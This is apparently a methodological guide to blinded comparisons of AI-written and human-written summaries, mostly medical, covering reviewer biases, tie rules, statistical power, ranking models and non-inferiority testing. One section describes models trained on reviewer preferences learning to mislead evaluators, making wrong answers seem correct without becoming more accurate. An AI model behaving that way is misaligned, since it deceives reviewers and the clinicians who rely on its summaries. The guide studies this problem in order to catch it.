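Hsu, Mei and Wang (2025), in *Leveraging Hierarchical Organization for Medical Multi-document Summarization*, recruited four people with postgraduate degrees in biomedical subjects to compare summaries of medical evidence. The human-written ones were the results and conclusions from the abstracts of Cochrane reviews. The others came from GPT-4, Claude 3 and the small model Mistral-7B, in eight configurations. The annotators saw two summaries at a time from randomly chosen sources, with the sources hidden. These are the win rates for the human-written summaries and for each model in its simplest configuration, from about 45 comparisons each:

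| Source | Preferred overall | Clearer | More relevant to the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written abstract | 20% | 9% | 58% |
| GPT-4 | 54% | 57% | 32% |
| Claude 3 | 81% | 81% | 16% |
| Mistral-7B | 36% | 30% | 40% |

The human-written abstracts won easily on relevance but lost badly on everything else. Across all nine sources, the overall win rate correlates strongly with the win rate for clarity (0.95) and tends to fall as the win rate for relevance rises (−0.76). These correlations rest on only nine sources, and annotators may have understood "relevant to the topic" in different ways. Still, asking annotators only which summary they preferred would have missed the human-written abstracts' lead on relevance.

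The comparison also favoured the models. Cochrane abstracts must report statistics for other researchers, while the models worked from one-sentence claims that Claude 2 had extracted from the studies. This simpler source material probably made the models' summaries easier to read.

Liu and colleagues got the opposite overall result with much newer models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. Their source documents included research papers, EU legislation, very long texts, sets of several documents and multimodal material. The crowd workers saw each human-written summary alongside one by each of the five models, unlabelled and in random order. They scored all six and ranked them by overall quality.

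The human-written summaries won 66% to 90% of comparisons against the five models. They led by 0.17 to 0.51 points on informativeness and on faithfulness to the source, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 beat them on coherence by 0.13 to 0.25 points. The human-written summaries also scored higher on the automated fact checks, by an average of 0.04 to 0.13 out of 1, when the tools could consult outside sources.

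The models' lead on coherence may have come from writing that was easier to follow. The models wrote simpler sentences than the human writers, repeated more of their vocabulary and kept closer to the order of the source document. The human writers also condensed the material more. Shorter texts repeat fewer words, but the human writers' vocabulary was more varied even on a measure designed to allow for length. Reviewers may rate simple sentences in a familiar order as coherent even when they say less.

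Liu and colleagues argue that earlier studies often found AI summaries competitive because a single overall judgement mixes fluency with content. That can't be the whole explanation, since their own workers also ranked the summaries by overall quality and clearly favoured the human-written ones. Scoring informativeness and faithfulness as well may have kept the workers focused on content. If so, they might have ranked the AI summaries higher had they been asked only to pick a favourite.

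The five models wrote in similar ways, so the human-written summary stood out in every set of six. Some workers may also have recognised it as human and scored it higher for that reason. But a general bias towards human authors should have raised its coherence scores too, and two of the models scored highest on coherence.

GPT-4o beat doctors in the emergency-department study, while models about two years newer lost to human writers here. This is probably because the doctors typed their sentences between interruptions, since the models' ability can't explain the difference.

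### Length, omissions and shared habits

Reviewers can favor a summary for its length, regardless of who wrote it. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the AI-written news summaries averaged 44 words and the human-written ones 36, although the prompts asked for similar lengths. The extra length may have helped the AI system reach its 55% win rate when the summaries were unlabeled. That advantage may have been deserved if the extra words contained something a reader would want to know.

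Reviewers don't always prefer longer summaries, however. The human-written summaries in Liu and colleagues' study were shorter than the models' and still won, and the radiologists at the Florida cancer centre strongly disliked GPT-4.1's long impressions. A team therefore can't correct for length by simply subtracting a few points from the AI system's score. It has to assess separately whether each summary covers what matters and whether it is quick to read.

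Reviewers can mark a summary down only for omissions they notice. In an invented example with perfect blinding, the AI-written summary leaves out an important fact in 30 of 100 pairs, the human-written one does so in 10 others, and neither does in the remaining 60. Reviewers who notice an omission always choose the other summary. When they notice none, they choose the AI-written summary 60% of the time because it reads more smoothly.

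If reviewers notice every omission, the AI system wins the 10 pairs in which the human author left something out and 36 of the 60 complete pairs, for a total of 46 out of 100. If they notice only half of the omissions, those decide only 20 pairs, and the AI system wins five of them. Reviewers choose on smoothness in the other 80, and the AI system wins 48. Its total rises to 53, so it wins the comparison even though the human-written summaries are better.

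Reviewers may also share habits with the people who wrote the human summaries. In the primary-care study, the reviewing doctors gave the doctor-written summaries a slightly higher overall score, even though more of them agreed that they understood GPT-4's summaries, that other clinicians would find those summaries useful, and that they could accept them for clinical use without edits.

GPT-4's main fault was superfluous information. After their workshops, the doctors who wrote and reviewed the summaries probably had a similar idea of what counts as superfluous, while GPT-4 had only its prompt. Its summaries would have lost points for breaking this shared convention even if no reviewer had recognised them as GPT-4's.

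Whether a shared idea of what to leave out is a bias depends on who will read the summaries. It helps colleagues in the same practice, but a newly arrived doctor might want some of the detail that the panel considered padding. At least some reviewers should therefore come from outside the group that wrote the summaries.

### Models trained to please reviewers

Developers often train models on people's choices between two texts, as OpenAI did with its Reddit summaries. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), rewards the model for writing what the judges prefer. That encourages accuracy when the judges can check the facts, but when they can't, a plausible error earns as much reward as a correct statement.

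Suppose 100 summaries contain 20 errors, of which reviewers can spot 10, and training on the reviewers' choices removes nine of those 10 but none of the others. The total falls from 20 to 11, and reviewers miss 10 of those 11. Because they now find one error instead of 10, the summaries seem ten times as accurate.

Wen and colleagues demonstrated a worse version of the problem in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). After this kind of training, their models were no better at giving correct answers, but they were better at convincing people that an answer was correct when those people had a few minutes to check it. Zhu and colleagues also warn that if judges favour texts that seem human, the training will teach models to seem human.

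Liu and colleagues' results fit this account. The strongest models did best on coherence, which a reader can judge from the summary alone, and worse on faithfulness, which requires checking the source. But these results can't show that training for approval was the cause. Writing fluently may be easier for a model than deciding what matters in a very long document, and developers also use training methods that don't depend on human opinion.

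A blinded comparison has a problem when reviewers read two summaries quickly and pick the better one, because developers trained the model to win that kind of judgment. Adding more reviewers of the same kind doesn't help, because they miss the same errors. At least part of the study has to use evidence other than their impressions, such as a check of individual statements against the source document.

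The table below lists the main biases, including two from earlier stages of a study.

| Bias | Does blinding remove it? | Design step that addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Prejudice set off by an author label | Yes | Hide the labels and restrict access to the allocation key |
| Prejudice set off by a recognisable style | Only where reviewers don't recognise the author | Make the layout uniform, ask the guess question, and estimate how far the bias could have moved the result |
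| Checking a text harder because AI might have written it | Only where reviewers don't recognise the author | Require the same checks for both summaries |
| Liking for polished prose | No | Score accuracy and completeness separately from style |
| Liking for long or short texts | No | Give both authors the same limit, or record length and report it |
| Missed omissions | No | Have a clinician list the essential facts before seeing either summary |
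| False statements that sound plausible | No | Give reviewers the source document and time to use it |
| Habits shared by reviewers and human authors | No | Include reviewers who use such summaries but did not write them, and put the agreed conventions in the AI system's prompt |
| A model trained to win reviewers' approval | No | Check a random sample of statements against the source document, whatever reviewers preferred |
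| Favouring the summary in a particular position | No | Randomise and balance the order |
| A weak comparator | No | Have reviewers rate the human-written summaries on their own merits |

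## Analysing preferences, ties and ratings

In the emergency-department study, reviewers preferred the AI-written one-liner in 50 pairs and the physician's in 38, and rated the other 11 pairs as ties. An analyst can calculate at least four different win rates for each author from these counts, depending on how the analyst treats ties.

### Four win rates from the same 99 pairs

| Rule | AI | Physician | Question it answers |
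|---|---|---|---|
| Wins out of all pairs | 50.5% | 38.4% | How often do reviewers actively prefer this author? |
| Ties excluded | 56.8% | 43.2% | When reviewers have a preference, how often is it for this author? |
| Ties split equally | 56.1% | 43.9% | How often would reviewers choose this author if they tossed a coin over every tie? |
| Win or tie | 61.6% | 49.5% | How often is this author's summary at least as good as the other? |

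The percentages in the last row add up to 111% because that rule credits every tie to both authors. The 81% figure for medical summaries, discussed earlier, has the same problem. OpenAI's GDPval also combined wins and ties in its headline figures. The rule suits a hospital that would accept a summary no worse than the doctor's, but readers need to see both authors' figures.

Excluding ties has the opposite weakness, because it hides how often reviewers saw no difference. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization*, senior doctors compared edited AI-written and physician-written summaries for freedom from invented details. They saw no difference in 129 of 200 evaluations, favoured the physician's summary in 52 (only slightly in 43 of these) and favoured the AI's in 19. The AI system's "win or tie" rate is 74%, but it won only 27% of the evaluations that weren't ties.

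A tie can mean that both summaries were flawed. One of Golchini and colleagues' reviewers rated a pair equal and commented that both sentences mentioned a blood clot in the brain that the final scan didn't appear to show. Under "win or tie", that pair counts as a success for both authors. A review form can prevent this by offering two kinds of tie, "both acceptable" and "neither acceptable".

The most useful results to publish are the numbers of comparisons in which reviewers preferred the AI summary, preferred the human summary, or declared a tie, since readers can calculate every rate from them. A team should also choose its main rate before scoring starts. When ties are as rare as they were here, the best choice is probably the rate that excludes ties, reported alongside the number of ties.

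### Could 50 to 38 be chance?

The 95% confidence interval for the AI system's 56.8% runs from 46.4% to 66.7%, so the result is compatible with anything from a slight preference for the physicians' sentences to reviewers preferring the AI's sentences twice as often as the physicians'.

A sign test is another way to check for an overall preference. It drops the ties and treats each remaining pair as a coin toss. If reviewers had no overall preference, 88 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 50 to 38, in either direction, about 24% of the time (p = 0.24). This is weak evidence either way on whether reviewers preferred the AI's sentences.

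With 88 untied pairs, either the AI or the human writers must win at least 54 (61%) to reach the usual threshold of p < 0.05. If the AI's true win rate is 57%, a study of this size has only about a one in four chance of reaching significance. If it does, the observed win rate will be at least four points too high. For this reason, significant results from small studies tend to exaggerate the true difference.

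### Why the ratings were so much clearer

The same reviewers clearly rated the AI's sentences higher. Golchini and colleagues averaged the three ratings of each sentence into an overall score, and the AI's sentences led by 0.63 points out of 5. That lead is nearly five times its standard error, while the lead in preferences is only about 1.3 times its standard error.

Part of the explanation is that a choice doesn't record the size of a difference. If tied pairs had equal scores and reviewers always preferred the sentence they had rated higher, the AI's wins must have been larger on average than its losses. Its lead of 0.63 points over 99 pairs adds up to about 62 points, so its 50 wins must outweigh its 38 losses by that amount. If wins and losses were equally large, each would have to be worth 5.2 points, but the largest possible difference on a scale from 1 to 5 is four.

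Either the AI must have won by larger margins than it lost by, for example an average of two points when it won and one when it lost, or reviewers must sometimes have preferred the sentence they had rated lower.

A reviewer could reasonably rate the AI's sentence higher for accuracy and completeness and still choose the physician's because it mentions the one old infection that matters today. The overall score weights the three qualities equally, but a reviewer choosing a favourite can weight them differently.

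Reviewers use rating scales differently. A reviewer who often gives 1s and 5s can move the average more than one who stays between 3 and 4, but in pairwise choices each reviewer gets one vote per pair. Averaging ratings also assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. Hack and colleagues avoided this assumption in their urology study by using a model for ordered categories, which estimates the size of the steps from the data.

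Statistical power is the chance that a study detects a real difference. If the differences between the summaries follow a bell curve, a sign test needs about 57% more pairs to reach the same power as a test that uses the size of each difference.

But low power can't be the whole explanation. The published standard error implies that the difference in overall score had a standard deviation of about 1.3 points across pairs. If those differences were normally distributed around the average of 0.63, the AI's sentence would score higher in about 68% of pairs. A sign test on 88 pairs would detect a 68% win rate more than 90% of the time. Reviewers chose the AI's sentence in 57% of untied pairs, and the upper limit of the confidence interval is just below 68%.

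The two remaining explanations are a few very poor physician-written sentences or a quality that the ratings didn't measure. Future studies could distinguish between them by reporting how often reviewers preferred the summary they had rated lower. The study is good evidence that reviewers found the AI's sentences more accurate when they checked them against the notes, but much weaker evidence that emergency doctors would prefer them.

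### Judgements that are not independent

The sign test and the confidence interval both assume that the choices are independent. But a reviewer who likes short summaries will like them in every pair, so that reviewer's tenth choice adds less information than the first.

In an extreme invented example, ten reviewers judge ten pairs each. Six always choose the AI-written summary and four always choose the human-written one, so the AI's win rate is 60%. An analyst who treats the 100 choices as independent gets an interval from 50% to 69%. But the study has only ten independent opinions, and the interval for six out of ten is 31% to 83%.

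Judgements of the same source document are also correlated. If the AI summary omits a patient's cancer, all three reviewers of that pair may mark it down for that one omission.

A mixed-effects model deals with both problems by splitting each rating into parts:

rating = overall average + effect of the author + reviewer's strictness + quality of the text + what is left over

The aim is to estimate the effect of the author. The model treats the reviewers and texts as samples from larger groups, and estimates how much strictness varies between reviewers and how much quality varies between texts. It does this with random intercepts, which are adjustments to the average for each reviewer and each text. Hack and colleagues included one for each reviewer and one for each abstract. When they added another for each of the 15 studies behind the abstracts, the results stayed the same to three decimal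 places. Every study had contributed one abstract per author, so an unusually difficult study affected all the authors equally.

Golchini and colleagues used a random intercept for each reviewer. They also tried one for each case, but dropped it because it explained almost none of the variation. One possible reason is that reviewers who see two sentences side by side exaggerate the contrast, marking one up and the other down. An ordinary random intercept can't represent this pattern, so the software may estimate the variation between cases as zero and make the interval too narrow. Analysing the difference between the two ratings in each pair is a simple check.

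Their model also assumes that the AI's advantage is the same for every reviewer. Differences in that advantage matter more than differences in strictness, which largely cancel out when the same person rates both sentences. Reviewers disagreed in this way in *Patient-Friendly Simplifications of Outpatient Reports Using Large Language Models via Few-Shot Prompting*, where two experts rated AI-written and human-written versions of medical reports on a scale from 4 to 20. A sports scientist rated the AI's versions 1.1 points higher than the human ones (p = 0.001), while a geriatrician rated them 0.6 points lower (p = 0.15).

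A model with a random slope can estimate a separate AI advantage for each reviewer. The interval then depends on the number of reviewers as well as the number of pairs. Without a random slope, the published intervals for the emergency-department ratings may be somewhat too narrow, though the lead on accuracy is large enough to hold even if they were considerably wider.

For choices between A and B, the equivalent is a logistic mixed model, which estimates the odds of choosing the AI-written summary. This model can fail in small studies. In *Evaluating ChatGPT-4 in the development of family medicine residency examinations* (Chaudhari, Meaney and colleagues, 2025), eight doctors judged 44 exam questions, some written by AI and some by experts, on yes-or-no quality criteria. For several criteria, nearly all the answers were "yes", the logistic models didn't reach a stable estimate, and the team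 switched to a simpler linear model. Naming such a fallback in the plan is sensible.

### What a single reviewer per case can't show

When only one reviewer judges each pair, the verdict depends on the quality of the two summaries, the reviewer's own preferences and chance. Researchers can still estimate an overall win rate from many pairs, but they can't tell which of these factors caused a particular loss.

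Golchini and colleagues' data can't show whether other emergency doctors would agree with the reviewers' choices. If any other emergency doctor would have made the same choice in every pair, the AI's sentence would really be worse for about 38% of these patients, and the hospital could look for what those patients have in common. But if reviewers choose almost at random, with a slight lean towards the AI, the counts could again be 50, 38 and 11, and there would be no such group to find.

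One reviewer's rating can be a very poor guide to a text's quality. In the urology study, the average quality rating from all eight reviewers had a reliability of 0.25, where 1 is perfect, which works out to about 0.04 for a single reviewer. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* had two of its 22 reviewers evaluate each summary, which at least shows where two doctors agree.

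### How many pairs a study needs

The number of untied pairs depends mostly on how far the true win rate, p, is from 50%. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level, the formula is:

pairs = (0.98 + 0.84 × √(p × (1 − p)))² ÷ (p − 0.5)²

If p is 0.57, the numerator is about 1.95 and the denominator is 0.0049, so the study needs about 400 untied pairs, more than four times as many as the emergency-department study had.

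This assumes independent choices. To allow for several choices by the same reviewer, the team multiplies the result by the design effect:

1 + (judgements per reviewer − 1) × correlation between one reviewer's judgements

If each reviewer makes five judgements and the correlation is 0.1, the multiplier is 1.4. Even a correlation of 0.1 means that reviewers' personal win rates for the AI typically differ from the average by about 16 percentage points. The last column below also allows for 11% ties, the rate in the emergency-department study.

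| True AI win rate | Untied pairs, independent choices | Untied pairs, five per reviewer | All pairs, including ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 780 | 1,100 | 1,230 |
| 57% | 400 | 560 | 630 |
| 60% | 195 | 270 | 305 |
| 65% | 85 | 120 | 135 |
| 70% | 47 | 65 | 75 |

Reading the packets for 630 pairs like those in the emergency department would take about 240 hours, shared between 112 reviewers. Few teams can recruit that many doctors, and asking fewer doctors to judge more pairs each is inefficient. If each reviewer judged 20 untied pairs instead of five, the multiplier would rise to 2.9 and the study would need about 1,160 untied pairs from 58 reviewers.

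With a correlation of 0.1 between choices by the same reviewer, 21 reviewers can never provide more information than 210 independent choices, however many pairs they read. That is too few to reliably detect a 57% win rate among doctors in general.

If judgments by the same reviewer had a correlation of 0.1 in the emergency-department study, the interval for the AI's win rate would widen from 46.4–66.7% to about 45–68%. The change is small because each reviewer judged fewer than five pairs on average.

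A team that can't get hundreds of pairs reviewed can still run a useful study if it plans to detect a larger difference, or makes ratings or counted errors the main result. The planned difference should be the smallest one that would change the hospital's decision, so the team shouldn't choose a 70% win rate just because it can get only 75 pairs reviewed.

### Comparing more than two authors

A win rate is enough to compare one AI system with one human author. If there are several AI systems, a statistical model can combine their win rates into one score for each author, human or AI. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model. According to *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026), it dates from 1929, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

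Each author has a strength, and the chance that one beats another is:

strength of the first ÷ (strength of the first + strength of the second)

If a doctor has a strength of 16 and AI system X has 25, X wins 25 ÷ (16 + 25), or 61%, of their comparisons. Only the ratio matters, so strengths of 32 and 50 would give the same answer. The model can also predict the result for two authors whose summaries were never compared directly, from how each did against a third.

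The Bradley–Terry model doesn't account for ties, so analysts need a rule for handling them. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) lists three: "forget" ignores ties, "spread" gives each author half a win, and "add" gives each a full win. For the emergency-department counts, the AI's estimated strength is 1.32 times the physicians' under "forget", 1.28 times under "spread" and 1.24 times under "add".

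Davidson's extension, from 1970, makes a tie a third possible outcome. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, give the three probabilities as proportional to these weights:

- the first author wins: the first author's strength
- the second author wins: the second author's strength
- tie: δ × √(first strength × second strength)

The parameter δ measures how common ties are. In the emergency-department study, it is 11 ÷ √(50 × 38), or 0.25. At that value, two equally strong authors would tie in δ ÷ (2 + δ), or 11%, of their comparisons.

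In an invented example, δ is 0.5 and the strengths are 16 for the doctor, 25 for system X and 36 for system Y. For the doctor against X, the tie weight is 0.5 × √(16 × 25) = 10, so the three weights are 16, 25 and 10, which add up to 51.

| Comparison | First wins | Second wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor against X | 31% | 49% | 20% |
| X against Y | 33% | 47% | 20% |
| Doctor against Y | 25% | 56% | 19% |

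Excluding ties, X beats the doctor in 61% of comparisons, as in the Bradley–Terry model, so Davidson's model does not change the win rate among untied comparisons. Firth and colleagues point out that when every author is compared with every other equally often, Davidson's model also ranks them in the same order as a league table with two points for a win and one for a tie.

An older alternative, by Rao and Kupper, assumes that a tie happens when a difference is too small for the judge to notice. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) contrasts this with Davidson's requirement that the ratio of two authors' chances of winning depend only on their strengths. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) explains that in both models, ties are more likely when the strengths are closer. Neither model suits a tie by which the reviewer means "I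 wouldn't use either of these".

In the 2022 paper on machine-learning algorithms, Davidson's model unexpectedly fitted clearly worse than all three simple rules. That test compared programs across datasets, not reviewers' opinions, but the result is a reason to check the model's predictions against the actual counts.

The most serious limitation is that both Bradley–Terry and Davidson's model place the authors in a single order. Suppose a third of reviewers rank the doctor first, then X, then Y. Another third rank them X, Y, doctor, and the rest Y, doctor, X. The doctor then beats X, X beats Y, and Y beats the doctor, each two times in three. Both models give all three equal strengths and wrongly predict 50% for every comparison. Disagreements between professions could easily produce a cycle like this, so a study should publish the counts for each pair of authors along with any ranking.

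### "No significant difference" does not mean "equally good"

A study that is too small will usually find no significant difference, even when the true difference is large. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts*, published in October 2026, is an extreme example.

Three senior physiotherapists together wrote 300-word summaries of two parts of an international consensus on rehabilitation for injuries of the meniscus, a piece of cartilage in the knee. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 summarised the same parts, once from a short prompt and once from a longer one that set out the steps. The experts and the models also used their summaries to answer clinical questions, including some with false premises. Three other physiotherapists, blinded to the source, rated all the summaries and answers.

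For each model, the team used a Friedman test to compare its two versions with the experts' version, based on how each reviewer ranked the three. With three reviewers and three versions, the lowest possible p-value is 0.0498, and only if the reviewers agree completely.

For the first part of the consensus, all three reviewers gave Claude's answers to the misleading questions 2 out of 2 and the experts' answers 1. They gave Gemini's answers 2 as well. Follow-up tests of each AI against the experts gave p = 0.083, the lowest value these tests can produce with three reviewers, and the paper reported no significant difference between AI and experts even though the reviewers were unanimous.

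The study could also have missed differences in the experts' favour. Every reviewer gave their first summary 5 out of 5 for understanding and reasoning, while the version Claude wrote from the longer prompt had a median of 3 (p = 0.06). The paper warns among its limitations that its results are not evidence of equivalence, but many readers will only see the title.

### Choosing and testing a non-inferiority margin

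To show that AI-written summaries are good enough, a team has to state in advance how much worse than human-written summaries they could be and still be acceptable, which is called the non-inferiority margin. The AI system passes only if the whole confidence interval for the difference between the two lies on the acceptable side of this margin.

Suppose the emergency-department team had decided beforehand that the AI should win at least 45% of untied pairs. The lower end of the interval is 46.4%, so the AI would have passed, even though the same data don't show that it is better. With a limit of 48%, the result would have been inconclusive. Allowing for a correlation of 0.1 between each reviewer's choices lowers the end of the interval to 44.9%, and the AI would then narrowly miss the 45% limit. A team that sets the limit after seeing the data could therefore choose one that gives the result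 it wants.

The number of pairs needed depends on the AI's true win rate. If that rate is 57%, about 135 independent untied pairs give an 80% chance of showing that it is above 45%. If the AI and human summaries are equally good, so that the true rate is 50%, the same chance requires about 785 pairs. Showing equivalence takes even more, because the confidence interval must also stay below an upper limit, such as 55%.

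Chaudhari and colleagues tested non-inferiority properly by setting a margin of ten percentage points beforehand and checking whether the confidence intervals stayed within it. Taken together, the AI-written exam questions were non-inferior on 11 of 17 quality measures. The team acknowledged that many intervals in the separate comparisons were too wide to support a conclusion and that the ten-point margin was subjective.

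Some studies claim non-inferiority without testing for it. Lu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of medical history documentation efficiency and quality based on GPT-4o*, compared GPT-4o with five trainee doctors, who wrote up 65 medical histories from the same transcripts. The trainees averaged 89.6 out of 100 and GPT-4o averaged 88.9. The team had set a margin of five points after consulting senior doctors, but cited a p-value above 0.05 to confirm that GPT-4o was not inferior. This is backwards, because a non-inferiority test requires a low p-value to rule out a deficit as large as the margin.

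The conclusion happens to be right by the team's own standard. The published figures give an interval from about 0.5 points in GPT-4o's favour to 1.7 points in the trainees' favour, well inside the margin. The margin is harder to defend, because Lu and colleagues expected the scores to have a standard deviation of 10 points and it was about 3. A history five points below the trainees' average would therefore be worse than roughly 97% of the trainees' histories, and few senior doctors would call that insignificant.

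*Quality and efficiency of integrating customised large language model-generated summaries* reports a non-inferiority study of 50 patient records, but its abstract gives no non-inferiority margin and says only that completeness and correctness "did not differ significantly". It also says that 57% of evaluators preferred the AI's summaries. There were ten evaluators, so the 57% must be a share of judgements, and readers need to know how many judgements there were.

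To choose a margin, a team can show clinicians pairs of summaries with known differences and ask which differences they would accept in exchange for the time saved. Serious errors need a separate, stricter margin. With a margin for overall quality alone, a team could have accepted the AI-written discharge summaries in Williams and colleagues' study, which nearly matched the physicians' on quality but had more potential for harm.

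## Revealing authorship after scoring and auditing a published study

A result of 50 wins to 38 should get the same description whether the 50 belong to the AI system or to the doctors. The surest way to do this is for the analysts to write the description before any of them knows which side won the 50.

### The order of unblinding

| Step | Who knows the authors afterwards | What can go wrong without it |
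|---|---|---|
| Lock the scores, guesses and comments | Key-holder | Someone "corrects" a score after learning whom it helps |
| Settle the exclusions and the analysis plan | Key-holder | The team drops pairs that hurt its favourite |
| Run the main analysis on authors X and Y | Key-holder | The analyst tries several rules for ties and keeps the most convenient |
| Open the allocation key to the analysts | Key-holder and analysts | Nobody can trace errors to their author |
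| Tell the reviewers | Everyone | Reviewers never learn what they preferred, although the team promised to tell them |

The team can lock the scores by sending a dated copy of the file to someone outside the project. If a reviewer later points out a mistake, the team records the correction beside the original score.

The team should write most of the analysis plan before scoring starts, but it won't anticipate every problem. One reviewer may have scored the same pair twice, and another may have finished a 20-minute case in 40 seconds. The team should decide how to handle such cases before authorship is revealed, when it can't yet tell whether a decision favors the AI or the human writers.

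Labeling the authors X and Y conceals their identities only if nothing else in the file reveals them. In the Florida radiology study, GPT-4.1's impressions were nearly twice as long as the radiologists', so an analyst with a column of word counts could have immediately worked out which letter stood for which author. Whoever prepares the file can leave out word counts and reviewers' comments until the main analysis is finished.

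A non-inferiority test depends on which author is the AI, so the analyst has to run it both ways. With the emergency-department counts, author X's interval would run from 46.4% to 66.7% and author Y's from 33.3% to 53.6%. If the limit were 45%, the AI would pass if it were X but fail if it were Y. The team can write both conclusions, then open the key and delete the one that doesn't apply.

### Checking the key and tracing errors

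Errors in the allocation key can change the result. Suppose the AI system won 60 of 100 pairs, but a sorting mistake swapped the authors in 20 rows of the key. The AI's expected number of recorded wins falls to 56, with 48 from the 80 correct rows and eight from the 20 swapped ones. If the whole key is reversed, the AI appears to have lost by 60 to 40.

Checking ten rows by hand would miss all 20 swapped ones about one time in ten. Having a program compare every displayed text with the stored AI output is safer and takes seconds. The reviewers' guesses about authorship can also expose a reversed key. In the primary-care study, reviewers identified the author about 90% of the time, so a reviewer who was right only 10% of the time would probably have had a reversed key. Because people seldom look for mistakes in a result they like, the team should run these checks whatever the result.

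If the key matching summaries to authors is accurate, the team can sort the errors by author and look for causes. If the AI wrote all seven summaries that missed an allergy, and the allergies in all seven records were on a scanned page, the model probably never received them. That would be a fault in the software around the model, which a hospital could fix without changing the model.

The team should interview reviewers about the reasons for their choices before telling them which summaries were AI-written, because once they know, they can no longer explain those choices without hindsight. The interviewer shouldn't know either, to avoid hinting at the answer.

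### Medical students' essays: asking before telling

In *Detecting Artificial Intelligence–Generated Versus Human-Written Medical Student Essays*, Doru, Maier and colleagues (2025) revealed who had written each essay only at the end of each interview. They gave 22 medical experts and 13 humanities scholars at a German university two pairs of essays each on medical topics. In each pair, a medical student had written one essay before ChatGPT was in general use, and the March 2023 version of ChatGPT had written the other from the same title and outline.

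The participants read the essays in their own time and ticked the one they thought was the chatbot's. In an interview one to two weeks after receiving the essays, they graded each one on six qualities, gave the reasons for their guess and rated their confidence. Then the interviewer told them which essay was the chatbot's and asked those who had guessed wrong what had misled them.

The reviewers identified authorship correctly in 48 of 69 decisions (70%), which gives a blinding index of 0.39. The medical experts were right 72% of the time and the humanities scholars 65%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Knowing the topic made no clear difference to accuracy.

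(The paper also says that 21 participants got at least one pair wrong and five got both wrong. That would make at least 26 wrong answers, but there were only 21. The number of participants with a wrong answer must be 16, and the paper seems to have counted decisions as people. Readers can catch such a slip only because it prints the counts.)

When participants correctly guessed who wrote an essay, they gave the students' essays notably better grades than ChatGPT's for fluency, internal logic and scientific quality. Among the humanities scholars, the grades hardly depended on whether the guess was right. The students' essays got better grades for their citations whichever way participants guessed, so that difference, at least, seems to reflect the texts themselves.

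Participants may have based their guesses about authorship on the essays' quality, as the headache specialists seem to have done, or their guesses may have affected their grades. They recorded their guesses before they gave any grades, so the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

Many who had guessed wrong said they had underestimated the students or overestimated ChatGPT, particularly its ability to argue coherently, describe the limits of current knowledge and suggest new research. This suggests they had noticed the quality of an essay but credited it to the wrong author, although people who have just learned of a mistake may invent a sensible reason for it.

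The reasons participants gave before disclosure are better evidence than the explanations they gave afterward. Doru and colleagues recorded 187 reasons before disclosure, and only three concerned content errors. Participants mentioned repetition 22 times, including 20 times about the essay they believed was ChatGPT's. After disclosure, the team asked only the people who had guessed wrong to explain their choices. Asking the others would also be useful, since people can guess correctly for bad reasons.

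### Scoring again after disclosure

Once reviewers know who wrote each summary, a team can also ask them to score the same summaries again. The change in scores shows how much an expert's opinion of a text depends on knowing its author, which matters to a hospital that will label its AI-written summaries.

The revised scores belong in a separate analysis, because they answer a different question. In this invented example, reviewers score the summaries out of 10:

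| | AI-written | Human-written | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded scores | 7.2 | 7.0 | AI leads by 0.2 |
| Scores after disclosure | 6.7 | 7.0 | Human leads by 0.3 |
| Average of the two | 6.95 | 7.0 | Human leads by 0.05 |

The table compares the summaries with authorship hidden in the first row and shown in the second. Averaging the two rows makes the AI and human summaries look equally good, but they were not rated equally in either condition.

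Part of the half-point fall may also come from the second reading, since reviewers may have found errors they missed the first time. The team can estimate this by having half the reviewers score again without learning who wrote the summaries. If their scores for the AI-written summaries fall from 7.2 to 7.0, the second reading explains about 0.2 points of the drop and disclosure explains the other 0.3. The team should add any new errors to the error log and leave the blinded score unchanged.

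Even with this control, re-scoring probably understates the effect of a label. Reviewers remember their first score, and a large change would look like an admission of prejudice. Experiments that assign labels at random avoid this problem because each person sees a text only once.

Doru and colleagues asked for explanations after revealing authorship, but not for new grades. Two other studies come close to re-scoring, but neither isolates the effect of learning who the author is. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, the same physicians rated answers to clinical questions with the AI models' names showing and later without them. The second stage used different questions and added an answer by a human researcher, so any change in the ratings could have several causes. The physicians had also read answers from each model with its name attached, so they may have learned to recognise its style.

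In *AbGen* (2025), experts scored AI-written plans for ablation studies, experiments that remove one part of a system to see what it contributes. After submitting their scores, the experts saw the plan from the original research and could adjust their scores for anything they had overlooked. This tests the effect of new information about the content, not about the author. The same two stages would also work for re-scoring summaries after reviewers learn who wrote them, as long as the team keeps both sets of scores.

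### What to publish

Many published evaluations don't report whether they were blinded. Of the 142 studies in *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, 41 reported blinding, 20 were unblinded, and 80 gave no information either way. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) checked computational linguistics papers against 20 reporting criteria. Most papers reported the qualities judged, the number of items judged and some information about the judges, but other details of the study design were often missing.

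TRIPOD-LLM is one of the reporting guidelines for medical studies of language models. It extends a guideline for models that predict a diagnosis or prognosis. *AI-enabled language technologies for language-mediated learning and clinical communication*, a review of dental education, drew partly on TRIPOD-LLM when it recorded each study's comparator, evaluators, blinding, agreement, prompts, number of outputs, model version and date of access. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied the TRIPOD-LLM checklist to studies of kidney medicine and found that details of the prompts were often missing and few teams had shared their code.

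Another guideline, CHART, covers studies of chatbots. *A cross-sectional comparison of five large language models* followed it and recorded the models' identifiers, how and when they were used, the prompts and the evaluation procedures. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* rated CHART above 80% in every domain of a standard test of guideline quality.

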